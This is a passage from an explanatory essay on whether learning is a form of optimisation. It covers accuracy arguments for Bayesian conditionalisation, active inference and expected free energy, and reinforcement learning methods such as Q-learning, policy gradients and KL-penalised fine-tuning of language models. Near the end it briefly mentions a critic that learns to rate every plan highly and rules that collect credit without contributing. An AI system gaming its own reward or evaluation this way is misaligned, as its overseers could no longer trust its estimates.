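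The argument supports making a plan, but not carrying it out. Once the coin has landed heads, the prior is out of date, and it isn't obvious why she should still use it to decide what to believe. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that she should use it, but count only the possibilities that fit the evidence. Conditionalisation then still gives the credence with the highest expected accuracy. Dmitri Gallow objected that someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to ignore the other possibilities, since ignoring them is a way of respecting evidence. Pettigrew (2023), in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, replies that such a person cares how accurate she actually is, and she has learned from the evidence that the other possibilities are not actual. This seems a good reply, although it assumes that she should trust what she has learned.

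### Doing better whatever happens

The third premise also has critics. Some decision theorists think it is rational to give bad outcomes more weight than expected value allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow in which a risk-sensitive version of Greaves and Wallace's argument leads to a different updating plan. Pettigrew and Briggs add that choosing an option with a low expected value is not inconsistent. For example, people who buy lottery tickets choose such an option, and a few of them win.

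Their own argument uses only the weaker principle that one should not choose an option if another is certain to do better, so it needs no expectations. They score a prior and an updating plan together, adding the penalty for the prior to the penalty for the credences the plan produces. They prove that for any pair that breaks conditionalisation, some pair that follows it has a lower total penalty in every possible state of the world. If the prior is probabilistic and the plan conditionalises, no other pair has a lower total penalty in every state.

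For example, suppose a woman has put her key in drawer A, B or C and thinks the three equally likely. A friend is about to tell her whether it is in C. If it isn't, she plans to move to credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, where conditionalisation would give 0.5 each. An alternative is to start with credences of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37, and to conditionalise, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 if the key is not in C. With squared penalties added up over the three drawers, the totals are:

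| Where the key is | Her prior and plan | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.747 | 0.740 |
| B | 1.947 | 1.826 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.617 |

She would do better with the alternative wherever the key is, and she can work this out before her friend says anything.

The argument shows that her prior and her plan do not fit together, but not which of them she should change. The better pair has a different prior as well as a different plan. Greaves and Wallace go further, because they hold her prior fixed and argue that she should update it by conditionalising. Pettigrew and Briggs compare her to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. He would have been better off doing neither, but that doesn't make it irrational to sell. They also admit that a sceptic could refuse to add up penalties from different times, on the grounds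 that only accuracy at a given time matters.

### What exactly one has learned

The expectation proof assumes that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a list in which exactly one is true, and that what she learns is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that a rational person need not meet these conditions. For example, someone about to switch on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without her learning it, because the radio might produce only static.

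Schoenfield proves that the plan with the highest expected accuracy is then to conditionalise on having learned the proposition, not on the proposition itself. Suppose that one rainfall in five is heavy, and that the station always reports heavy rain but reports light rain only a quarter of the time. If the listener hears only that it is raining, conditionalising on the rain leaves her credence that it is heavy at 0.2. But the rain is heavy in half of the cases where she hears of it, because reported heavy rain (0.2 × 1) is as common as reported light rain (0.8 × 0.25). Conditionalising on having learned of the rain gives her a credence of 0.5, which lowers her expected penalty from 0.34 to 0.25.

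One might reply that she really learned only that the radio reported rain, but Schoenfield answers that static could drown out a report too. Taking her evidence to be a proposition about her own experience helps only if she could never fail to notice the relevant feature of that experience, such as the newsreader's accent. Gallow worries instead that some of the plans Schoenfield compares are not available to a person who cannot tell what her evidence is.

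Schoenfield's result corrects the usual statement of the rule, but it does not support the view that learning is not optimisation, because the best plan still maximises expected accuracy. The learner still conditionalises, but on a different proposition.

### Beliefs that are not chosen, and beliefs that change the facts

People can decide to carry an umbrella but cannot simply decide to have a credence of 0.615, so it may seem odd to apply a theory of choice to beliefs. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, replies that the theory can be used to assess credences from outside and need not be advice to the believer. This is reasonable, since we can rank two thermometers by accuracy even though thermometers do not choose their readings. But on this interpretation, it is a theorist who compares the options, and the learner need not do so.

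A harder problem arises when a belief affects whether it is true. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she can do it. The student's prior credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim, was 0.5, so by conditionalising she should now have a credence of 0.5. Her expected penalty is then 0.25. If she became certain of either success or failure, she would be right, and her penalty would be zero. Greaves thinks that only these extreme credences are rational, and Carr disagrees. In a similar case of Selim Berker's, 80% of patients do not recover from an illness, but believing that one will recover brings about recovery. Berker thinks that the patient is not required to believe it, even though the belief would be true.

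Schwarz's *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* quotes another of Greaves's cases, in which one false belief makes many accurate ones possible. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If Emily believes what she sees, her best option is a credence of 0.5 that each will come out, which gives a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that the child isn't there, she can also be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, so her total penalty is 1, all of it from the false belief.

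These cases do not refute Greaves and Wallace's theorem. Greaves and Wallace weight each state of the world by the agent's prior credence in it, whichever credence she then adopts. Carr argues that the weighted sum is therefore not her expected accuracy in the ordinary sense when her beliefs can change the facts. One can take account of those effects, as decision theorists usually do, and give up conditionalisation in such cases. Or one can keep the fixed weights and conditionalisation, but then one can no longer justify the rule by saying that belief aims at truth. Carr prefers to keep the rule and accepts that it needs a new justification.

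The accuracy argument that credences should obey the laws of probability faces the same difficulty. Joyce and Pettigrew restrict the argument to cases where believing something does not affect the facts. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein keep it in full, arguing that different rules apply to beliefs and actions because beliefs are supposed to fit the world while actions are supposed to change it. Michael Caie and Berker would abandon the argument.

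The restriction is enough for the coin, because nobody's credence can alter a toss that has already happened. But Emily's case shows that conditionalising is not the same as pursuing accuracy by every available means, which would lead her to persuade herself that the child she sees is not there. Conditionalising is the best response to evidence only in the sense that no other response has higher expected accuracy when the facts are held fixed.

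### Calculating the answer and searching for it

Some Bayesian learners do search. In a large model, the number corresponding to 0.65 is a sum over too many hypotheses to compute exactly. Engineers then often use *variational inference*, which means choosing a manageable family of credences and searching it for the member with the lowest F. Knoblauch and colleagues show that no other approximation from the same family can have a lower F.

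The coin example is simple enough to solve by either search or direct calculation. A program that runs gradient descent on F, starting from a credence of 0.5 that the coin is biased and moving by 0.2 times the slope at each step, reaches 0.594, then 0.612, then 0.615. The learner at the start of this section reached 0.615 by dividing 0.40 by 0.65, without trying any other value. As with the best matching rule for the melons, the result is optimal whether or not the learner searched for it.

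## Beliefs, desires and the aims of learning and acting

A driver who expects a clear road but finds a tree across it can change her expectation or move the tree. Changing the expectation is learning, and moving the tree is acting for a goal. Philosophers who think learning and optimising are two processes often start from this difference. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats both responses as ways of reducing the same quantity.

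### Two lists and one basket

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known example in 1957. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists are identical. If the man's list says "butter" but he has bought margarine, he has to change what is in the basket, because changing the list wouldn't correct his mistake. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, he should correct his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes that philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's list because the world should match them.

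The contrast between belief and desire is hard to make precise. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a person sees that it is false, while an unsatisfied desire tends to persist and lead to action. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, gives a counterexample to each claim. Someone who wants a car to be red now may stop wanting it on seeing that the car is blue, and someone who trusts an old friend may go on believing in his innocence however bad things look. Other philosophers say that the world *ought* to fit our desires, which would implausibly include a desire to murder someone out of curiosity.

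Frost concludes that no single relation runs in two directions, and that Anscombe never said one did. For Anscombe, the shopper's mistake was in what he did, and the detective's was in what he judged. Frost's criticism weakens the usual contrast between belief and desire but leaves a contrast between judging and acting, which is closer to the one between learning and optimising.

Even so, the example shows what counts as a mistake, but not how anyone finds the right answer. A detective who sees only the shape of the shopping bag might compare hundreds of possible lists and keep the one that best explains the bulges. He would be optimising, and he would still have to correct his list if it turned out to be wrong. Direction of fit can therefore show at most that learning and acting need different objectives, not that learning never works by optimisation.

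### Why wishes should not correct beliefs

The argument from wishful thinking shows why the objectives have to differ. Suppose a hiker comes to a footbridge and thinks it equally likely to be sound or rotten. Each time she presses it with her foot, a rotten bridge is four times as likely to creak as a sound one. If she conditionalises, her credence that the bridge is sound falls to 0.20 after one creak and 0.06 after two.

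She would like the bridge to be sound, because the next one is two hours away. Suppose this wish affects her beliefs, so that at each update she minimises F minus twice her credence that the bridge is sound. F is the score from the previous section, which is lowest at the Bayesian posterior. At each update, the creak divides the odds that the bridge is sound by 4, but the wish multiplies them by e², about 7.4. Her credence therefore rises to 0.65 after one creak, 0.77 after two and 0.998 after ten.

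The hiker's wish is a good reason to test the bridge, and to cross it if it is safe. But once the wish affects her beliefs, she can't tell whether crossing will get her what she wants. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes belief change as a similar trade-off, between preferences over one's own beliefs and the cost of moving away from earlier ones. The wishful hiker is therefore also optimising, but she mistakenly applies to her beliefs an objective that belongs to her plans.

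Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, thinks people mostly avoid this mistake because different signals correct different parts of the brain. He compares the brain to an actor-critic system, in which an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow. On his account, errors in predicting sensory input correct the model of the world, and errors in predicting reward correct the critic. Neither changes in order to increase reward. A critic that did would learn to rate every plan highly, which would make its estimates useless for choosing between plans.

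*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* quotes and rejects a second argument from Byrnes. When a prediction fails, the outcome shows what the right prediction was. A driver who expected to drive 6 km and drove 8 knows that she should have expected 8. But if she takes a 10 km route to town D, she doesn't learn from the drive that another route was only 9 km. Byrnes infers that one algorithm can't handle both prediction and action, although one equation may cover both. *A reply to Byrnes* answers that the two algorithms belong to a single system, and that we should study the whole as well as the parts. It quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that the only purpose of perception is to guide action.

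This answer is compatible with most of what Byrnes claims, since two parts can work closely together and still need different corrections. But his second argument is weaker than his first, which applies however good the agent's model is. A driver with an accurate map can work out which route she should have taken, so she lacks feedback on her choice only while she lacks a good model.

### One quantity for perceiving and acting

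The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, which belongs to a family of theories that philosophers call *predictive processing*. Its basic quantity is *variational free energy*, the F of the previous section. F is the divergence of the agent's credences from the posterior, plus −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability her model gave in advance to the observation o. In this theory, −log p(o) is called the *surprise*, and free energy is an upper bound on it, as *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) explains.

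An agent can reduce free energy through perception, by updating her credences to the posterior, so that only the surprise remains. She can also act to change what she will observe, so that the observation o is one with a high probability under her model. The woman with the coin gave heads a probability of 0.65 and tails 0.35, so her surprise would be 0.43 at heads and 1.05 at tails. If she could turn the coin over before looking at it, she could reduce her expected free energy by making sure it showed heads.

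That would be a strange thing to do, because she expected heads without wanting it. The theory needs to explain why agents make only some of their expectations come true.

### The dark room

Critics illustrate the same difficulty with a creature in a dark, silent room. It predicts darkness and silence and is always right, so its surprise is as low as it can be. If it only minimises prediction error, it seems to have no reason to leave. People and animals do leave such rooms, and the ordinary explanation is that they want food, company or something to look at.

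Some defenders reply that the creature also expects to have a full stomach and a normal body temperature. When it gets hungry, its observations conflict with these expectations, and it can remove the conflict only by going out to eat. For this to work, the expectation of a full stomach has to persist despite hunger, since otherwise the creature could reduce its prediction error by learning to expect hunger. In the theory's terms, the expectation must have high *precision*, the weight the agent gives to a prediction relative to the evidence of the senses.

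The philosopher Andy Clark turns this into a general theory of desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, report his view that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we had already acted. Someone who wants coffee predicts that she is holding the cup, and the mismatch between this prediction and her empty hand moves her arm. The precision of the prediction determines how strongly it motivates her. On this view, one kind of state serves as both belief and desire.

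Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at the same time. A single prediction can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it on the mug. Defenders had suggested that the brain turns down its sensory signals during a movement so that they don't correct the false prediction, but people can see the error and adjust when something knocks their arm off course as they reach for an object. Yon and colleagues also point out that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A prediction with enough weight to work as a desire therefore responds too little to evidence to work as a belief.

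They add that some people with drug addictions feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions they believe have no effect. Neither case refutes Clark outright, because he could treat the urge and the expectation as two different predictions. He would then have to explain why one prediction drives action and the other responds to evidence, which is most of what people mean by the difference between a desire and a belief.

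Colin Klein's objection concerns learning. Suppose a woman drinks water when she is thirsty because she firmly predicts that she will. She has to keep that prediction through a long walk without water, or she would learn to expect to stay thirsty. But she has to drop it as soon as she hears that the water is contaminated. One could add an exception for contaminated water, then others for salt water, other people's water and so on, but the list would never end. If beliefs and desires are separate, she needs no such list, because she can learn that the water is contaminated and still want a safe drink.

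### Expected free energy

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a different way for an agent to choose between plans. The agent gives each plan an *expected free energy*, G, and tends to choose plans for which it is low:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − E[log P*(o)]

Here E is the average over the observations o that the agent expects if she follows the plan. The information gain is how far she expects those observations to move her credences about the hidden state of the world. P* is a probability distribution that represents her preferences by giving higher probabilities to the outcomes she prefers. A plan scores well if it will teach her something, is likely to lead to preferred outcomes, or both.

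Suppose the creature in the dark room is certain to stay hungry if it stays inside. Outside there is a bush that is equally likely to have berries or not, and if it has berries the creature will eat them. Going out would show the creature whether the bush has berries, so the information gain is log 2, or 0.69. Staying in would teach it nothing. The table gives the expected free energies for three sets of preferences.

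| Preference given to being fed | Preference given to being hungry | G if it stays | G if it goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the creature goes out mainly to eat. In the second, it goes out because it will learn something, though it doesn't care whether it eats. In the third, it stays where it is. Expected free energy therefore solves the dark room problem for creatures with suitable preferences. But the creature's beliefs about the room and the bush are the same in all three rows, so they can't explain why it leaves only in the first two.

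Researchers also write the same quantity as *risk* plus *ambiguity*. Risk is how far the outcomes a plan is likely to produce diverge from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) use a version with preferences over states and also subtract terms for *novelty*, which is what the agent expects to learn about how the environment works.

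### Is a preference just a belief about the future?

Some defenders deny that P* brings desire back into the theory. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that a preference is simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. *A reply to Byrnes* likewise describes goals as beliefs about the future.

Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for a probability distribution. Whether such a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on what it does and what can change it. In the usual computer models, the agent stores what it knows about its environment in two tables, A and B, and its preferences in a third, C. Observations change A and B but not C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to blue and lives somewhere entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its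 beliefs and desires can vary independently, which makes it what philosophers call a Humean agent, after David Hume.

An experiment by Sajid and colleagues, which Junker and colleagues discuss, shows what can happen without this independence. The simulated agents updated their preferences in the same way as their beliefs, so they came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. When they met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to seek out the obstacles. Their expectations had corrupted their preferences, which is the reverse of wishful thinking. A better rule for learning preferences might solve the problem, but Junker and colleagues argue that such a rule would have to use something other than the evidence that updates beliefs.

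Defenders of active inference have also moved towards distinguishing beliefs from desires. In a 2020 paper quoted by Yon and colleagues, Friston and his co-authors claimed that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". But in *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include Friston, write that the theory explicitly preserves the classical structure of belief and desire. An agent can believe that it is in one state while desiring an outcome that has not yet happened. They add that when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause may be inaccurate beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong assumption in its model. Listing preferences separately from beliefs would make little sense if preferences were just more beliefs about the world.

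The mathematics supports the later position. Variational free energy scores credences against observations the agent already has, whereas expected free energy scores plans by their future results. Torresan and colleagues explain that the theory joins the two by assuming in advance that the agent is more likely to follow plans with low expected free energy, and then treating the choice of a plan as inferring which one the agent is following. The probability of each plan is proportional to e^(−G−F), where G is the plan's expected free energy and F measures how well the plan fits the observations so far. Choosing becomes a kind of inference, but only because the theorist has put the agent's preferences into the prior. *A reply to Byrnes*, although it criticises him, suggests treating these preferences, and the tendency to act on them, as starting assumptions that the theory does not derive.

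According to a more ambitious version of the theory, the *free energy principle*, anything that persists behaves as if it minimises free energy. If the principle is only a way of describing things, it applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as to people, and it leaves open what happens inside them. In that case, it does not show that desires do not really exist, as some people think it does. We could describe a lizard that moves to a warm stone as seeking reward, or as making its prediction of a steady body temperature come true. We cannot tell from either description whether the lizard has separate states for where it is and where it would like to be.

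A shared objective therefore keeps the distinction between belief and desire, but places it inside the formula. Torresan and colleagues tested four agents that navigated a grid and differed only in their preferences. Those with preferences for intermediate steps did best at reaching the goal, but learned less about how their moves changed their position. The agents learned about the grid from experience, while the researchers set their preferences in advance.

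The common formula is still useful because it measures information and preferred outcomes in the same units. In the first row of the table, going out beats staying in by 1.79, of which 0.69 comes from what the creature would learn and 1.10 from the chance of a meal. An agent can therefore weigh information against food, but someone still has to supply the preferences that determine the food's value.

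## How reinforcement learning joins fitting and choosing

In active inference, the agent's preferences are part of its model, whereas a reinforcement learner usually gets its objective one reward at a time. It has to find out how the world works while deciding what to do. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes this as a control problem combined with statistical estimation. Reinforcement learning is therefore a good test case for whether learning and optimising are one process, two, or an overlap.

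### Feedback that does not name the right action

When the fruit seller cuts open a melon, she sees whether it is ripe, regardless of her guess. *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of university slides, calls this feedback instructive because it gives the correct answer whatever the learner did. A reward is evaluative because it scores only the action the learner took. For example, the driver's 10 km trip didn't show her that a shorter route existed.

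Rewards can also come late. Sutton's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* describes the field as learning by trial and error from "only delayed evaluative feedback". A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12.

The learner's behaviour also determines what data it gets. The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation depend on the sample coming from the same source as the new cases, but the driver sees only the roads she takes, so her sample changes with her policy. She will discover her mistake if she takes a road because she wrongly thinks it is short, but if she wrongly thinks a road is long, she will avoid it and may never find out.

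Reinforcement learners therefore have to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares two simple ways of doing this. One is to take the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random from all the actions. The other, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. When two actions have estimated rewards of 4 and 6, the worse one gets a probability of 5% under the first rule and 12% under the second. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the probabilities are 5% and 45%. Neither rule depends on how much the learner would find out from an action.

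### Learning what a situation is worth

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the value of each situation under a given policy. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the situation it has reached:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one and r is the reward. The discount γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the step size α controls how far the estimate moves.

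Suppose a busker plays at the station in the morning and at the market in the afternoon. He estimates that being at the station is worth 2 and being at the market is worth 4, in tens of pounds. One morning he earns 1 at the station and walks to the market. With a discount of 0.9, this is evidence that the station is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. His error is 4.6 − 2 = 2.6, so with a step size of 0.1 his new estimate of the station's value is 2 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.26.

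He can correct his estimate for the station without waiting until the end of the day, or of his career. But only 1 of the 4.6 is money he has earned. The other 3.6 comes from his estimate for the market, which may be wrong and will change, so it is not obvious that the rule lowers any fixed loss.

A busker who follows the same daily round whatever he earns can still learn what the round is worth. He is fitting a value function without maximising anything. Murphy calls this *policy evaluation*, as opposed to *policy optimisation*, which looks for the best policy.

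### Learning what each action is worth

*Q-learning* estimates the value of each action in each situation, on the assumption that the learner will act as well as possible afterwards. The learner keeps a table of these estimates, called Q, and corrects an entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the driver's entry for taking the road from A to C is −11, because she used to think the 8 km road was the best way on from C. She has since found the way through B, so her entries at C are now −8 for the road to D and −6 for the road to B. She drives from A to C again, for a reward of −3. With no discounting, the corrected estimate is −3 − 6 = −9. Her error is 2, and with a step size of 0.5 the entry rises from −11 to −10.

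The Q-learning update uses −6 even if she then takes the road to D, out of habit or to explore. Temporal-difference learning that evaluated her habit of taking that road would use −8, the value of following it. With Q-learning, she can therefore learn about the best policy while following a worse one.

She fits the table and also maximises, once to find the best next action for the update and again when she chooses a road. Both searches are small on this map. When actions are continuous, as in setting the angle of a robot's arm, finding the highest Q can be a substantial optimisation problem. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge when an approximation, such as a neural network, replaces the table, meaning that its estimates never settle down.

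### Adjusting the policy itself

A *policy gradient* method changes the parameters of the policy in the direction that raises expected reward. The difficulty is that the learner sees the rewards of its own actions and not the slope of expected reward. It can estimate the slope by making each action it takes more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed:

change in θ = α × (reward − baseline) × (slope of log π(a) with respect to θ)

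Here θ is a parameter of the policy, π(a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and the baseline is a number that doesn't depend on the action.

On Sundays, the busker has time for only one of his two places. The station pays 1 and the market pays 3, but he doesn't know this and chooses each half the time. Let raising θ make the market more likely, in such a way that the slope is 0.5 if he goes to the market and −0.5 if he goes to the station. With a step size of 0.1, θ changes as follows:

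| | No baseline | Baseline of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After a Sunday at the market | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| After a Sunday at the station | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Without a baseline, a Sunday at the station makes him more likely to go back there, because he earned something. Over many Sundays, he still shifts towards the market because the steps in that direction are larger. With a baseline of 2, his average Sunday earnings, earning 1 at the station makes him less likely to return, so every step is towards the market.

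The busker has to learn the baseline too. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function that the learner fits by temporal differences. The critic supplies the baseline, and its estimates can also stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet. For example, the busker's error of 2.6 that morning meant that things were going better than expected, so the actor would become more likely to choose what he had just done.

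The learner fits the critic to what happens and changes the actor to maximise expected reward. Murphy notes that policy gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different one might be better. Without a critic, these methods can be slow because their estimates of the gradient are noisy.

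### Planning with a learned model

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the learner fits a model of what each action leads to and what reward it brings, then searches the model for a good plan. The driver could record the length of each road the first time she takes it, then add up the lengths of all four routes as she did when she had a map. She would find the 9 km route even if she had never driven it from end to end. This reduces the amount of experience the learner needs, which matters for a robot that can break while gathering it.

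Here the fitting and the maximising are easiest to separate, but they still affect each other. Suppose she misreads the 8 km road from C to D as 2 km. The route A–C–D then looks 5 km long, and she chooses it. A search for the best plan tends to favour roads that look too good in the model. When she drives the road, she can correct the mistake, so her planning also determines what she learns next. Murphy notes that researchers often alternate the two stages for this reason, using a partly learned policy to collect data for a better model.

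| Method | What the learner fits | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | The value of each situation under a given policy | Nothing |
| Q-learning | The value of each action, if the best actions follow | Estimated value, over the available actions |
| Actor and critic | The critic's value function | Expected reward, over the actor's parameters |
| Planning with a learned model | The results and rewards of actions | Predicted reward, over plans |

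### When maximising reward has the form of Bayes' rule

In one important case, the policy that maximises an objective is also what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose the learner starts with a policy π₀ and looks for the policy q that maximises

J(q) = (expected reward under q) − β × (divergence of q from π₀)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured how far credences had moved from the prior. The number β says how heavily to penalise the learner for leaving its starting policy. The best policy is

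π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood.

A language model, a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to it, gives an example. Suppose it is equally likely to give a rude or a polite reply, with rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 1. Reweighting gives 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50 for rude and 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 for polite. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. These also have the highest score:

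| Probability of a polite reply | Expected reward | Divergence from the start | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the starting policy) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The proof is that J equals β × log Z minus β times the divergence of q from π*, so J is highest when q is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this is mathematically the same proof used for variational inference. −J/β is the score F that the Bayesian posterior minimised, with r/β in place of the log-likelihood.

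Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use this result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* to explain how developers adjust language models to human preferences. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the text with the highest reward, or texts tied for it, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. One excellent answer may be enough when training on a single problem, but a language model that always wrote the same story would be of little use. With the penalty, the model keeps much of its original variety.

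Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the text repetitive and less fluent. Other methods that minimise a divergence get comparable results, though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They also mention a way to use the same target without changing the model, by generating replies and discarding some of them. In the example, one could keep every polite reply and keep a rude one with probability 1/e, about 0.37. The remaining replies would be 27% rude and 73% polite.

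The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian interpretation but notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. That makes it harder to credit the penalty for the method's success. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward rises during training, and gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

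### Inferring the actions of a successful agent

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, extends the idea to sequences of actions. He adds to each step an imaginary observation that the step was "optimal", with probability e^reward. (Rewards must never be positive, but one can ensure this by subtracting a constant.) He then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent took.

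For the driver, the reward for a route is minus its length. If the four routes are equally likely beforehand, the inference gives the 9 km route a probability of 0.66, the 10 km route 0.24, the 11 km route 0.09 and the 14 km route less than 0.01. She can make the best route as probable as she likes by multiplying all the rewards by a large enough number. The resulting policy maximises expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the actions. Adding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a policy that gives every action the same probability.

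The method goes wrong when the results of actions are uncertain. Suppose the hiker reaches her footbridge without having tested it, and it is equally likely to be sound or rotten. Crossing gives a reward of 0 if the bridge is sound and −10 if it is rotten, while walking to the next bridge gives −2. Crossing gives −5 on average, so she should walk. But if she supposes that everything went well and infers what she did, crossing gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e^(−10), about 0.50, while walking gets e^(−2), about 0.14. She would cross with a probability of 0.79. Supposing that she crossed and everything went well, she would also be almost certain that the bridge was sound.

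This is the same mistake as letting a wish affect her beliefs. Levine explains it as an assumption that the agent can influence the results of its actions as well as the actions themselves. He solves it by holding the probabilities of the results fixed and letting only the policy change. The hiker then compares e^(−5) with e^(−2), and crosses with a probability of 0.05. Choosing still resembles inferring, but only if we separate the agent's beliefs about the world from its policy and don't let the reward change those beliefs.

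### What the likeness leaves out

The "likelihood" in these formulas comes from someone's preferences, not from evidence. When the coin landed heads, the learner gained evidence about the coin, and the two hypotheses gave heads definite probabilities. A reward of 1 for politeness gives the language model no evidence about whether people are usually polite. Someone has decided that politeness is better and has chosen a value of β to set how much better. Halving β would raise the probability of a polite reply to 0.88 without any change in the facts.

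The resulting probabilities also don't represent the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. O'Donoghue and colleagues show this with a problem in which an agent can repeat any action as often as it likes. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 or −2 every time, with even odds, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the uncertain action once and keep using it if it gives 2. If it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with taking the safe action, but never has to try it again.

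The uncertain action has an expected reward of 0, so inference of Levine's kind gives it a low probability. With 1,000 actions, almost all giving a reward of about 1, that probability is about 1 in 2,700 when the rewards enter the exponential unscaled. Yet the agent believes there is a 0.5 probability that this action is the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues contrast this with *Thompson sampling*, an old method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, and so would try the uncertain action half the time. They acknowledge that Levine's approach has produced algorithms that do well when exploration is not the main difficulty, and they propose a small change that makes the approach account for uncertainty.

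### Where corrections come from

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *credit assignment problem* as that of associating actions with their long-term consequences. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski argues that this problem makes learning to act different from learning to predict. He presents the argument as a conjecture, and it has four steps:

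1. To learn, an agent needs a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. A prediction provides one, because the agent can move it towards what it observed.
3. A reward does not, because the agent doesn't know which of its actions brought the reward or what other actions would have brought.
4. An agent that learns to act therefore has to get its direction from something that can already be corrected, such as a prediction of future reward.

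This develops Byrnes's contrast between correcting a prediction and correcting a choice. Demski thinks the argument applies even to "model-free" methods. A critic predicts how much reward will follow, though not what the agent will see. Other model-free learners practise in a simulator, which is a model that the programmers supplied.

On this view, an agent needs one level of learning for predictions and another for actions, and has to protect the prediction level from the action level. Demski's example of what can go wrong comes from John Holland's work in the 1970s on programs made of many small rules. The rules passed credit to one another for useful services, and some accumulated a lot of it by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. This resembles Byrnes's worry about a critic that learns to rate every plan highly. But Demski is not happy with the division, because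 practical aims ought to affect what an agent tries to predict and how much computing it uses for each prediction.

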